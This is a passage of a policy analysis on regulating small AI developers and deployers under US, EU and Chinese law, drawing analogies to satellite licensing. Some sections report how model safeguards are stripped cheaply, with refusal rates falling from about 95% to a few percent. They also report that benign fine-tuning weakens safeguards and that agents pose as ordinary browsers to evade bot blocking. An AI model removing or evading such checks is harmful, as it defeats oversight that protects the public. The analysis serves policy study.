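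Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that confining AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so that one breach or bad decision could affect everyone. They preferred resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage no matter who has the technology. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

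Judging by the lag figures, Toner's buffer might give defenders roughly half a year. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software weakness in January. On Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills, an open-weight model would match it in July or August, and an attacker could then do the same thing with no provider watching. An open-weight model that runs on a home computer might follow by about the next January.

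Developers can repair a lot of software in half a year. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in the previous month. But users are protected only once they install the fixes. In October Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had produced working attacks on a popular program, at about $1,000 each, after the program's makers had published the fixes but before users received them. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

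Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued for resilience on practical grounds. The debate in its title was about access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that only approved organisations may use. The newsletter pointed to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. An outside evaluation found that on structured cyber tasks it was competitive with leading closed models released one to two months earlier, though it was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. The newsletter agreed with those who said that "the genie is out of the bottle".

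"Moot" is too strong, because the exception it mentions is important. The open model was behind at finding new flaws, which is the skill defenders most need time to prepare for, so restricting Mythos could still give them some months. The NCSC's account raises a stronger objection to relying on restriction. It listed illegal resellers alongside cheap open models, so some attackers were also getting hold of hosted models and would still have had a source under a ban on open weights.

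Restriction also burdens people it does not target. If developers could not publish capable models, the broadcaster or clinic that adapts one would have to rent one instead and accept the provider's terms. Mozilla reported that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

Potential victims bear the costs of resilience. A large bank can pay for constant monitoring, but a small charity that uses AI to summarise letters may have no security staff, so cheap AI can help it with its work and also make it an easier target. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would need public money or shared services to reach such organisations. The NCSC's advice to follow good practice is sound, but organisations have left known weaknesses unfixed for years, and a six-month buffer alone will not change that.

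Protection against cyberattacks of the kind the NCSC described has to come mainly from resilience, because the models are already out and the weaknesses are old. The case for delaying release is stronger where defenders cannot fix the weakness quickly. Semafor mentioned both biological and cyber capabilities among those that users can unlock by stripping out a model's safeguards. A software company can send out a fix in days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best to develop, make and distribute. An extra six months before a model with dangerous biological capabilities became free to download would therefore help defenders much more than the same delay for a model that finds old faults in websites.

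## Could AI have licence tiers and gatekeepers like those for satellites?

Nearly every private satellite operator needs a licence, and regulators have tried to give low-risk applicants a quick answer. AI law in the United States and the European Union instead puts duties on a few large developers, exempts most smaller ones, and does not require anyone to get a licence before training, publishing or running a general-purpose model.

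### Three American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, set the pattern for the other states. It defines a "frontier developer" as any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model for general use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When releasing such a model, the developer must publish a short report covering, for example, the model's intended uses. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

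A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of its assessments. The state receives these documents but has no power to block a model's release.

The extra duties depend on revenue, not on how dangerous a model is. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and have to file only the short report and the incident notices. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

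New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment gave it the same $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the act. The act therefore leaves out almost everyone involved in diffuse AI deployment, as well as the websites and cloud companies that could act as gatekeepers.

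Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the requirements to undergo audits and publish frameworks start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

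Only a handful of models so far were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more developers each year, including some who are no longer at the frontier. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions annually and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

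A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set one national standard with duties that depend on the developer's size. Two House members introduced it in July 2026, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act reaches much smaller developers. It treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained program, while a system is a product built with one, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool.

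In guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) set an indicative line at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American figure. A model above it that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Whoever puts such a model on the EU market under their own name is its "provider" and must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
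- tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training material;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and need not appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It may verify users' identities, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country.

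The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

Under the Commission's test, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. A modifier above the threshold has to document only the changes, unless the original has systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply as well. The Commission admitted that few modifications would currently meet the test.

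These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Most small firms are more likely to face the rules on systems. In July 2026 the EU changed several of these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. The dates in the table come from that regulation and from a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026). A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system in the course of their work.

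| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Do not offer or use AI to make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Providers and deployers of any size | 2 December 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
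| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Help staff to understand AI | Providers and deployers | Already in force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, education and policing | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for safety parts in regulated products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 |

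The deployer duties don't apply to hobbyists, because the Act exempts purely personal use. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or subject to the bans or the disclosure rules.

### A five-person firm under two sets of rules

Suppose five people start a firm that sells software to recruitment agencies. They download an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tune it on 20,000 documents of about 1,000 tokens each. Three passes through the documents make 60 million tokens of training. The firm plans two products, one that flags discriminatory wording in job adverts and another that ranks applicants.

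Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

- **Original training:** 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Fine-tuning:** 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

In California, SB 53 does not apply to either product. The original model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even if it were larger, the law would not cover the firm, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that the developer itself used. The firm does not have to tell any AI regulator that it exists. Ordinary employment and discrimination law still applies if its software treats applicants unfairly.

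In the EU, the firm would become a provider of the model only if its fine-tuning used more than 9 × 10²³ operations, a third of the number used to train the original. The firm used about 1/80,000 of that threshold. To exceed it, the firm would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, the equivalent of five billion CVs.

The firm is the provider of its own software, so what the software is used for matters more than the computing. According to Mayer Brown's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, a tool that spots discriminatory wording is not high-risk. If the tool has a chat window, the firm must tell users they are talking to an AI. If it drafts new adverts, the firm may have to mark the text as machine-made.

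The ranking tool is high-risk. From December 2027 the firm will need technical documentation, a quality-management system, training data that meets quality criteria, and an assessment before sale. For recruitment software, the firm can normally carry out this assessment itself. Small firms can use a simplified documentation form and a quality system proportionate to their size.

The firm must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a five-person firm would get such an agreement from a company on another continent whose model it downloaded without speaking to anyone.

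The high-risk duties will apply to systems already in service on the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A firm that begins selling its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a competitor that starts a month later would face.

Now suppose that the firm drops recruitment and strips the safeguards from a powerful model so that the model will write attack code for security testers. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of stripping safeguards at a few thousand dollars. For the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, the estimate was $4,400, and removing the safeguards cut the share of harmful requests that the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6% (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,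 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

The Commission's test would miss this. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, $4,400 buys about 8 × 10²¹ operations. A third of 10²⁵ is more than 400 times as much. The guidelines do say that a modifier should become a provider when the modification significantly changes systemic risk, but computing is a poor measure of that change because the cheapest modifications can be among the most dangerous.

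### What a licence tier would need

Proposals to license AI have mostly concerned large developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress adopted neither proposal.

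Extending licensing to small actors, with a quick route for the harmless majority, would first require a point at which they must apply. For satellites, that point is launch. The EU has a rough equivalent in "placing on the market", which covers selling access to a model, uploading it to a public website or building it into an app. But a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home places nothing on the market, and neither does a clinic that fine-tunes a model for its own letters.

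The regulator would also need criteria that applicants could check in advance. The FCC could ask for a satellite's mass, altitude and collision risk, which an engineer can calculate before launch. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI. The European Commission noted that developers plan their training runs carefully enough to know beforehand whether they will cross a threshold. But small models keep improving, so the same amount of computing power produces more capability every year.

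Testing a finished model measures danger more directly, but only for the version tested. An examiner who measured how often the Zhipu model refused harmful requests would have found it fairly safe, but would have got a quite different result after someone spent $4,400 removing its safeguards. A useful test would have to measure what the model can do without those safeguards.

Intended use is the easiest thing for a small firm to state in advance. A recruitment firm, for example, knows whether its software ranks applicants. This suggests a design similar to the FCC's part 100. Ordinary uses would need no permission. A firm with a sensitive use would certify that it met the criteria, and the regulator would have a few weeks to object. Only firms that could not certify this would need a full review.

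A regulator could handle the licence applications only if the list of sensitive uses were short. If one in a thousand of the models added to Hugging Face each year needed a licence, the regulator would receive about 900 applications a year, three times as many as the FCC received for satellites of all sizes in 2024.

The regulator would also have to be able to refuse a licence, and somebody would have to act on the refusal. Nobody in the launch chain did so in Swarm's case, though somebody could have. A firm that already has an AI model on its own computer doesn't need a company like a launch provider to deploy it, so no such company could block it.

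### Cost, speed and enforcement

Small companies object first to the cost. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that it told EU policymakers the high-risk duties were disproportionate for its members. ACT has an interest in lighter rules, but EU lawmakers agreed with part of the complaint, conceding in the Digital Omnibus that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected.

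The FCC eased a similar burden by cutting its fee for small satellites, and an AI regulator could base its fees on revenue. The five-person firm could probably manage a few hundred dollars and a few days of paperwork, since it already pays five salaries. A volunteer who publishes a model for a minority language has no revenue, so any scheme would need to exempt non-commercial work or license it for free.

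A subtler difficulty is that firms can be unsure which rules apply. The EU addresses this with regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test their systems under an authority's supervision. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), national authorities now have until August 2027 to set up a sandbox, and small firms would get priority in a possible EU-wide one.

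Delay is a more serious problem. If a regulator took as long to review a closed model as part 100 allows the FCC for a satellite application, a comparable open-weight model could be free to download by the time the review ended.

Writing the rules can take even longer. The EU postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Certification lets a firm go ahead while officials check, but it does not work without published standards. An AI licence that began before its criteria were ready would repeat this mistake, and small firms would suffer most because they cannot afford lawyers to work out what the criteria might require.

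The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could enforce a licence against someone with a downloaded model. The best reply is that most businesses depend on others. The recruitment firm needs agencies to buy its software, and an agency could ask to see a licence, as a cautious launch broker now does. Hospitals, insurers and governments could do the same.

This would reach careless firms, whose badly tested ranking tools could turn away thousands of qualified people. It would do very little about the attackers the NCSC described, who have no customers to question them. Licensing small actors is therefore a reasonable way to regulate sensitive commercial uses but a poor way to prevent deliberate misuse. Governments that used it to stop attackers would put most of the cost on people who were never going to attack anyone.

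### Who could refuse a small AI user?

A supplier might stop a small actor that a regulator cannot stop directly. Four kinds of company stand between a newcomer and a working AI system.

**Model developers** have the most control when they host the model themselves. They can read what customers ask, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. They can also admit only approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Developers can even monitor fine-tuning if they have customers upload the training examples and keep the weights themselves.

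Determined customers get around these checks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and train their own models to match. Bot Mutiny reported that three US security agencies described six developers' campaigns as "industrial-scale" in a joint advisory in September 2026. A small criminal group has fewer resources, but it can buy access from an illegal reseller.

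A developer that publishes its weights sees none of this. Its last chance to refuse access comes before release, when it can test how easily others could misuse the model or hold back a dangerous one. EU lawmakers recognised this difficulty in the Digital Omnibus, which calls for developers to respond to misuse with corrective measures that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

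Hosting sites such as Hugging Face are the closest equivalent to a launch company, because so many models and users pass through them. A site has a record of who uploaded a model and which account downloaded it. It can remove a model, and developers can require users to log in and share contact details before downloading one. Because downloads are so concentrated, checks on the most popular models would cover most downloads.

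The law requires little of these sites. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer who uploads a model is its provider, not the site. New York's law also doesn't cover hosts. A government could require sites to check users, but anyone who passed the check could then put the model on another site or give it to a friend on a disk. Stricter checks would probably also send some users to sites in other countries.

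Cloud providers, which rent out computers, know who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. They usually don't know what the customer does with the chips, and many businesses would leave a provider that checked. A provider that rents out a ready-made model knows more, because it runs the model itself and can monitor requests.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check was based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting duty on one that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty but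 left the 2021 order in place.

Even if the rule had been finalised, it would have missed most small actors, because it applied to foreign customers and required reports on large training runs. The recruitment firm's fine-tuning would take one chip about three hours at full speed, or perhaps ten in practice, and cost around $20. No cloud company could pick that out from millions of other jobs. Customer checks would be more useful against someone running hundreds of attacking agents at once on one of the largest open-weight models, because those models need powerful servers. That customer could still rent from a company abroad or break into somebody else's account.

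**Chip sellers** know the least about how AI is used, though they know who bought the hardware and where they shipped it. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export its most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the limits several times since. The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill from May 2025, would also require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

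Such controls can slow a company that needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, but they hardly affect someone who needs only one. Shops sell suitable graphics cards to gamers, the second-hand market is large, and many small actors already own the hardware. A rule strict enough to reach them would have to cover ordinary home computers.

None of these companies is in quite the same position as a launch company. A cubesat team needs a launch company every time it wants to fly, but an AI user can avoid each of the four after downloading a model once. Hosting sites and cloud providers also have competitors who might skip the checks. The FAA's review can bind every American launch company, but no American agency has equivalent power over the websites where people download models.

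### What happens when the developer is abroad

The House report shows how widely a model can spread without passing a check. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) pointed out that neither had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

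Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. If outsiders struggled to trace the source of a well-known company's flagship product, they are unlikely to trace the source of a model from a five-person firm.

The report's two Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese technology, and their warnings about Beijing's aims rest partly on classified briefings. Their evidence on the companies is stronger, since much of it comes from the companies' own written answers. DoorDash's answers also suggest less cause for alarm than the report does. The company estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

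American law gives the government little control over developers like Zhipu. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Holding back Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months.

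European law has a similar gap. The AI Act applies to developers anywhere who put a model on the EU market, and it requires those outside the EU to appoint a local representative whom regulators can contact. Open-source developers are exempt from that requirement unless their models pose systemic risk. Some Chinese developers may lose the exemption because their newer licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms.

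The committees therefore focused on the companies using the models. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This restriction resembles the FCC's market-access rule for foreign-licensed satellites. It could work well on companies that want government contracts, but the recruitment firm, which has none, could keep using Qwen.

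On 16 October 2026, China's government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

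The outright bans are narrower. They include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The draft is not final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

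Only a developer's own government can stop an open-weight model before anyone abroad has a copy, so its role is the closest in AI to that of the country that launches a satellite. If China applied its rules strictly, foreign start-ups could lose access to the newest Chinese weights and have to rent the models from Chinese companies, which could then monitor their use and refuse them service. But China would choose what to release in its own interest, and a British charity worried about cyberattacks would have no say. The controls would also come too late for models already released, so a firm running Qwen on its own server would be unaffected.

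## Could registers, identifiers and safe defaults work for AI?

Licences and gatekeepers work by refusing people, and someone who already has a model on their own computer can mostly ignore a refusal. The UN register, the identification of objects in orbit and natural compliance did not depend on refusal, and AI has a rough counterpart of each.

### China's register of AI services

Since April 2024, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published lists of the generative AI services that companies have filed with it. Companies must file services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI law for businesses, describes the same test in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media. The test does not depend on company size or the computing power behind the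 model.

In China, companies with their own models file with the national office. A company registers with a local office instead if its app only calls a model that someone else has filed. By the end of October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that the totals ten months earlier were 748 and 435.

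Local registration in China is probably the closest thing in AI to a lighter process for small operators. Officials vet the model once and require less of each app built on it, much as launch companies trust the cubesat dispenser and require less of each satellite. The local list more than doubled in ten months while the national one grew by two-thirds, which suggests that firms without their own models are using the lighter process, though the regulator does not publish the firms' sizes.

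Every app must show users the name of the model behind it and the filing or registration number. Anyone can check the number, and some gatekeepers do. Huawei has added a check on filings and AI labels to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The UN satellite register has no similar check, because satellites are entered after launch and no company asks to see the entry.

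According to the same announcement, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents between April and early July 2026, over six times the number of entries on both lists combined. The violations they were looking for included failure to file, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. The regulator did not break down the total by violation, so unfiled services could account for anywhere from a small share of it to most of it.

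No one knows how many services should be on the lists. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months, against 2,200 entries in total on the lists. The comparison is rough, since many of these companies will never launch a product or will sell only to other businesses. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also exclude anyone who does not offer a service to the public in the country, so a person who runs a downloaded model at home has nothing to file.

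A filing is also limited evidence that a model is safe. The test about public opinion shows that controlling political content is a large part of the purpose of filing, and a model can satisfy officials on that point while still being useful to a fraudster.

### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act also requires a register, but it covers uses rather than models. Anyone who sells a high-risk system for a listed purpose, such as recruitment, must first enter it in a central database. The Commission will run the database, and most of its contents will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, an annotated text of the law.

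The five-person recruitment firm's entry for its applicant-ranking tool will give the firm's name and contact details, the tool's purpose and whether it is still on the market. The agencies that use the tool will not appear, because only public bodies and those acting for them have to register as users, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a trial version of the database. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that the product exists but not whether a particular agency used it.

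The law lets a provider decide that its own system in a listed field carries little risk, but the provider must still register it. The Commission tried to drop this duty in the Digital Omnibus and failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Lawmakers kept it because they considered registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", in the words of the European Union regulation.

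The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shortens the registration form for providers of exempt systems. They no longer have to supply a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is on sale. The public will see that a firm has claimed an exemption but not why, although national authorities can ask for the full assessment. The change saves a small firm perhaps an hour, but it removes information that would have helped outsiders notice honest mistakes, which is a poor trade when inexperience causes so many of the errors.

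*EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the database itself is late and that the Commission will not open it until the second half of 2027. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules but not the separate article on registration, so companies could in theory have had to register from 2 August 2026 in a database that did not exist. A more sensible reading is that nobody has to register yet, because the article defining "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027, though small firms may not know the question exists.

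### Voluntary lists of agents

Researchers have tried to build registers without any legal duty behind them. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first public database of AI agents in use. The researchers found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks.

A year later, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer products in more depth. It included 30 of 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be a ready-to-use, general-purpose product with at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub, or else come from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry safety schemes. These criteria exclude almost every small developer.

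Even for these well-known products, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The earlier index had a better response, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the academic groups it included. This suggests that some small developers may be more willing to explain themselves than large ones, though academics have reasons to be open that start-ups lack.

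Publishing an index of this kind can shame developers, much as McDowell's list of unregistered satellites shamed governments. But the index does not identify who is using an agent, because each entry describes a product, which may have a million users.

### What a missing entry tells us

McDowell could measure the gaps in the UN register by comparing it with the American tracking catalogue, but there is no second list of AI systems to check a register against. Chinese officials found violations through patrols, technical screening and reports from the public, but these methods don't show what share of all violations was found.

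A missing entry is also harder to interpret for AI. A satellite is usually missing from the UN register because of a clerical lapse. An AI system may be missing because its operator does not know the rule, is deliberately breaking it, or has no duty to register. The firm that strips the safeguards from a powerful model to write attack code for security testers would have no duty to register it in Europe, since the database covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing. But the firm's harmless advert-checking tool might need an entry if it counts as a recruitment system that the firm has judged to be low-risk.

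Registers of small AI actors are therefore most useful for contacting people. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model, officials can use a list of the apps built on it to see whom to warn. China's rule that apps must name their model would make it fairly easy to list the apps of businesses that deal with the public.

### Identifying an agent

An AI agent filling in forms on a website can look much like a person using a browser. Suppose a charity's agent gets stuck and submits the same form to a council's website thousands of times. The council's staff can block the internet addresses that the requests come from, though this may also block some innocent visitors. They cannot ring the charity, because they do not know whose agent it is. Similarly, a satellite operator who sees an unidentified cubesat approaching does not know whom to contact.

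In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. Anyone dealing with the system could use it to look up facts such as safety certificates or past incidents. An investigator would know where to start, and someone facing a malfunctioning agent would know whom to ask to shut it down. They thought identifiers were most worthwhile for agents that can do a lot of damage, for example by spending money or contacting people.

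Agents can identify themselves in three ways, some easier to fake than others. Any program that visits a website sends a line of text describing itself, but the developer can put anything in it. A company can also publish the internet addresses its agents use, so that a website can check where a request came from. The strongest method is a digital signature. The company signs each request with a secret key, and the website detects forgeries by checking the signature against the company's published public key.

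Few agents used any of these at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 published both a stable description and their addresses. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21 of the 30, they found no sign that the agent told people by default that it was an AI. Sellers of business agents generally left this disclosure to their customers, so a small firm that buys one may have a legal duty to disclose without knowing it.

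A signature from ChatGPT Agent identifies OpenAI, not the customer. The council would have to ask OpenAI, which could find the charity in its account records. The UN register works similarly, since an entry leads to a government that should know the operator. OpenAI is better placed than most governments because it has an active account for each customer and can stop the agent itself.

This is the most promising part of the idea for small deployers. The charity would not have to do anything, because the platform signs every request on its behalf. Someone who runs an agent independently could also create a key, but website owners have little reason to trust a stranger's key. If websites admitted only the agents of a few familiar companies, honest independent developers would lose access and the largest platforms would gain customers. A scheme that any agent operator could join cheaply, with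 a working contact address as the main condition, would avoid some of this.

The bigger obstacle is that websites may block agents that identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity said such assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. Another product in the index, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past systems designed to block bots. Reminders helped fill gaps in the UN register, but they will probably achieve much less with developers who have a commercial reason to stay anonymous.

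### Marking what AI produces

Provenance marks do a similar job for pictures, sound, video and text. Some are signed records attached to the file that state which tool made it, as in the C2PA standard, which a group of technology and media companies developed. Others are patterns hidden in the content that software can detect later, such as Google's SynthID. A signed record can carry more detail, but a screenshot of the picture won't include it. A hidden pattern survives some editing, but heavy changes can destroy it, and finding it usually requires the right detector.

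Only three of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied supported marks of this kind. Developers now face more legal pressure to add them. In the EU, systems launched since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the start, and older ones had until 2 December. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and the hidden label must include the service provider's name or code. Chinese officials can therefore trace a labelled picture to a company, which can look for the user.

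These measures don't catch people who want to hide. The software that marks an open-weight model's images is often separate from the model, so a user can leave it out. An anonymous operator can also run an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser. A valid mark is good evidence of where a picture came from, but most real photographs have no mark, so a missing one doesn't show whether a picture is real or AI-generated. Radar can detect a satellite that nobody has identified, but people may not notice that a machine is behind an unidentified agent's activity or an unmarked picture.

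Identifiers and marks are still useful for accidents. They let a website owner contact the charity whose agent is out of control, and they let a newspaper check an image from a firm that isn't trying to deceive anyone. Relying on them as the main defence against fraud would be a mistake, especially if people came to believe that anything unmarked was genuine.

### Safe without trying

Most small satellites met the 25-year limit naturally, without any effort by their owners. A similar default in AI would be a protection built in by the supplier that still works when the deployer is careless or has lost interest.

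Hosted models come closest to having safe defaults, because the developer's refusal training, monitoring and repairs cover every customer automatically. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so decisions at three companies protected the customers of dozens of products. This concentration also means that one bad update could expose every customer who depends on the updated model.

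An agent's permissions matter as much as the model behind it. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of 13 platforms for building business agents described optional guardrails but no way to confine an agent to a safe area. A customer who never opens the settings gets whatever the platform chose. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, chose safer defaults than most. Its agents ask for approval before acting unless the customer changes the setting, and they work mainly inside the customer's own records. But an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval.

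A rule about default settings could therefore help small deployers at almost no cost to them. The EU has included something similar in its ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such images if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The test is what an ordinary user can do with the product as delivered. Lawmakers listed possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

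Defaults last only while people use the products that have them, just as natural compliance depends on which flights launch companies sell. A firm that moves from a hosted model to a cheaper open-weight one may lose the developer's monitoring without noticing, because the new model works just as well for everyday questions.

### Do safeguards survive modification?

A downloaded model still has its training to refuse certain requests, but that safeguard is unreliable. A model first learns from an enormous quantity of text, some of it hazardous, and the developer then trains it to refuse. The hazardous knowledge remains, and further training can weaken the refusals, as the House committees' estimate for Zhipu's model showed.

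Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the training examples were harmless. This matters more to most small actors than deliberate tampering does. A clinic that trains a model on its own letters may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests, and would have no reason to test for the change.

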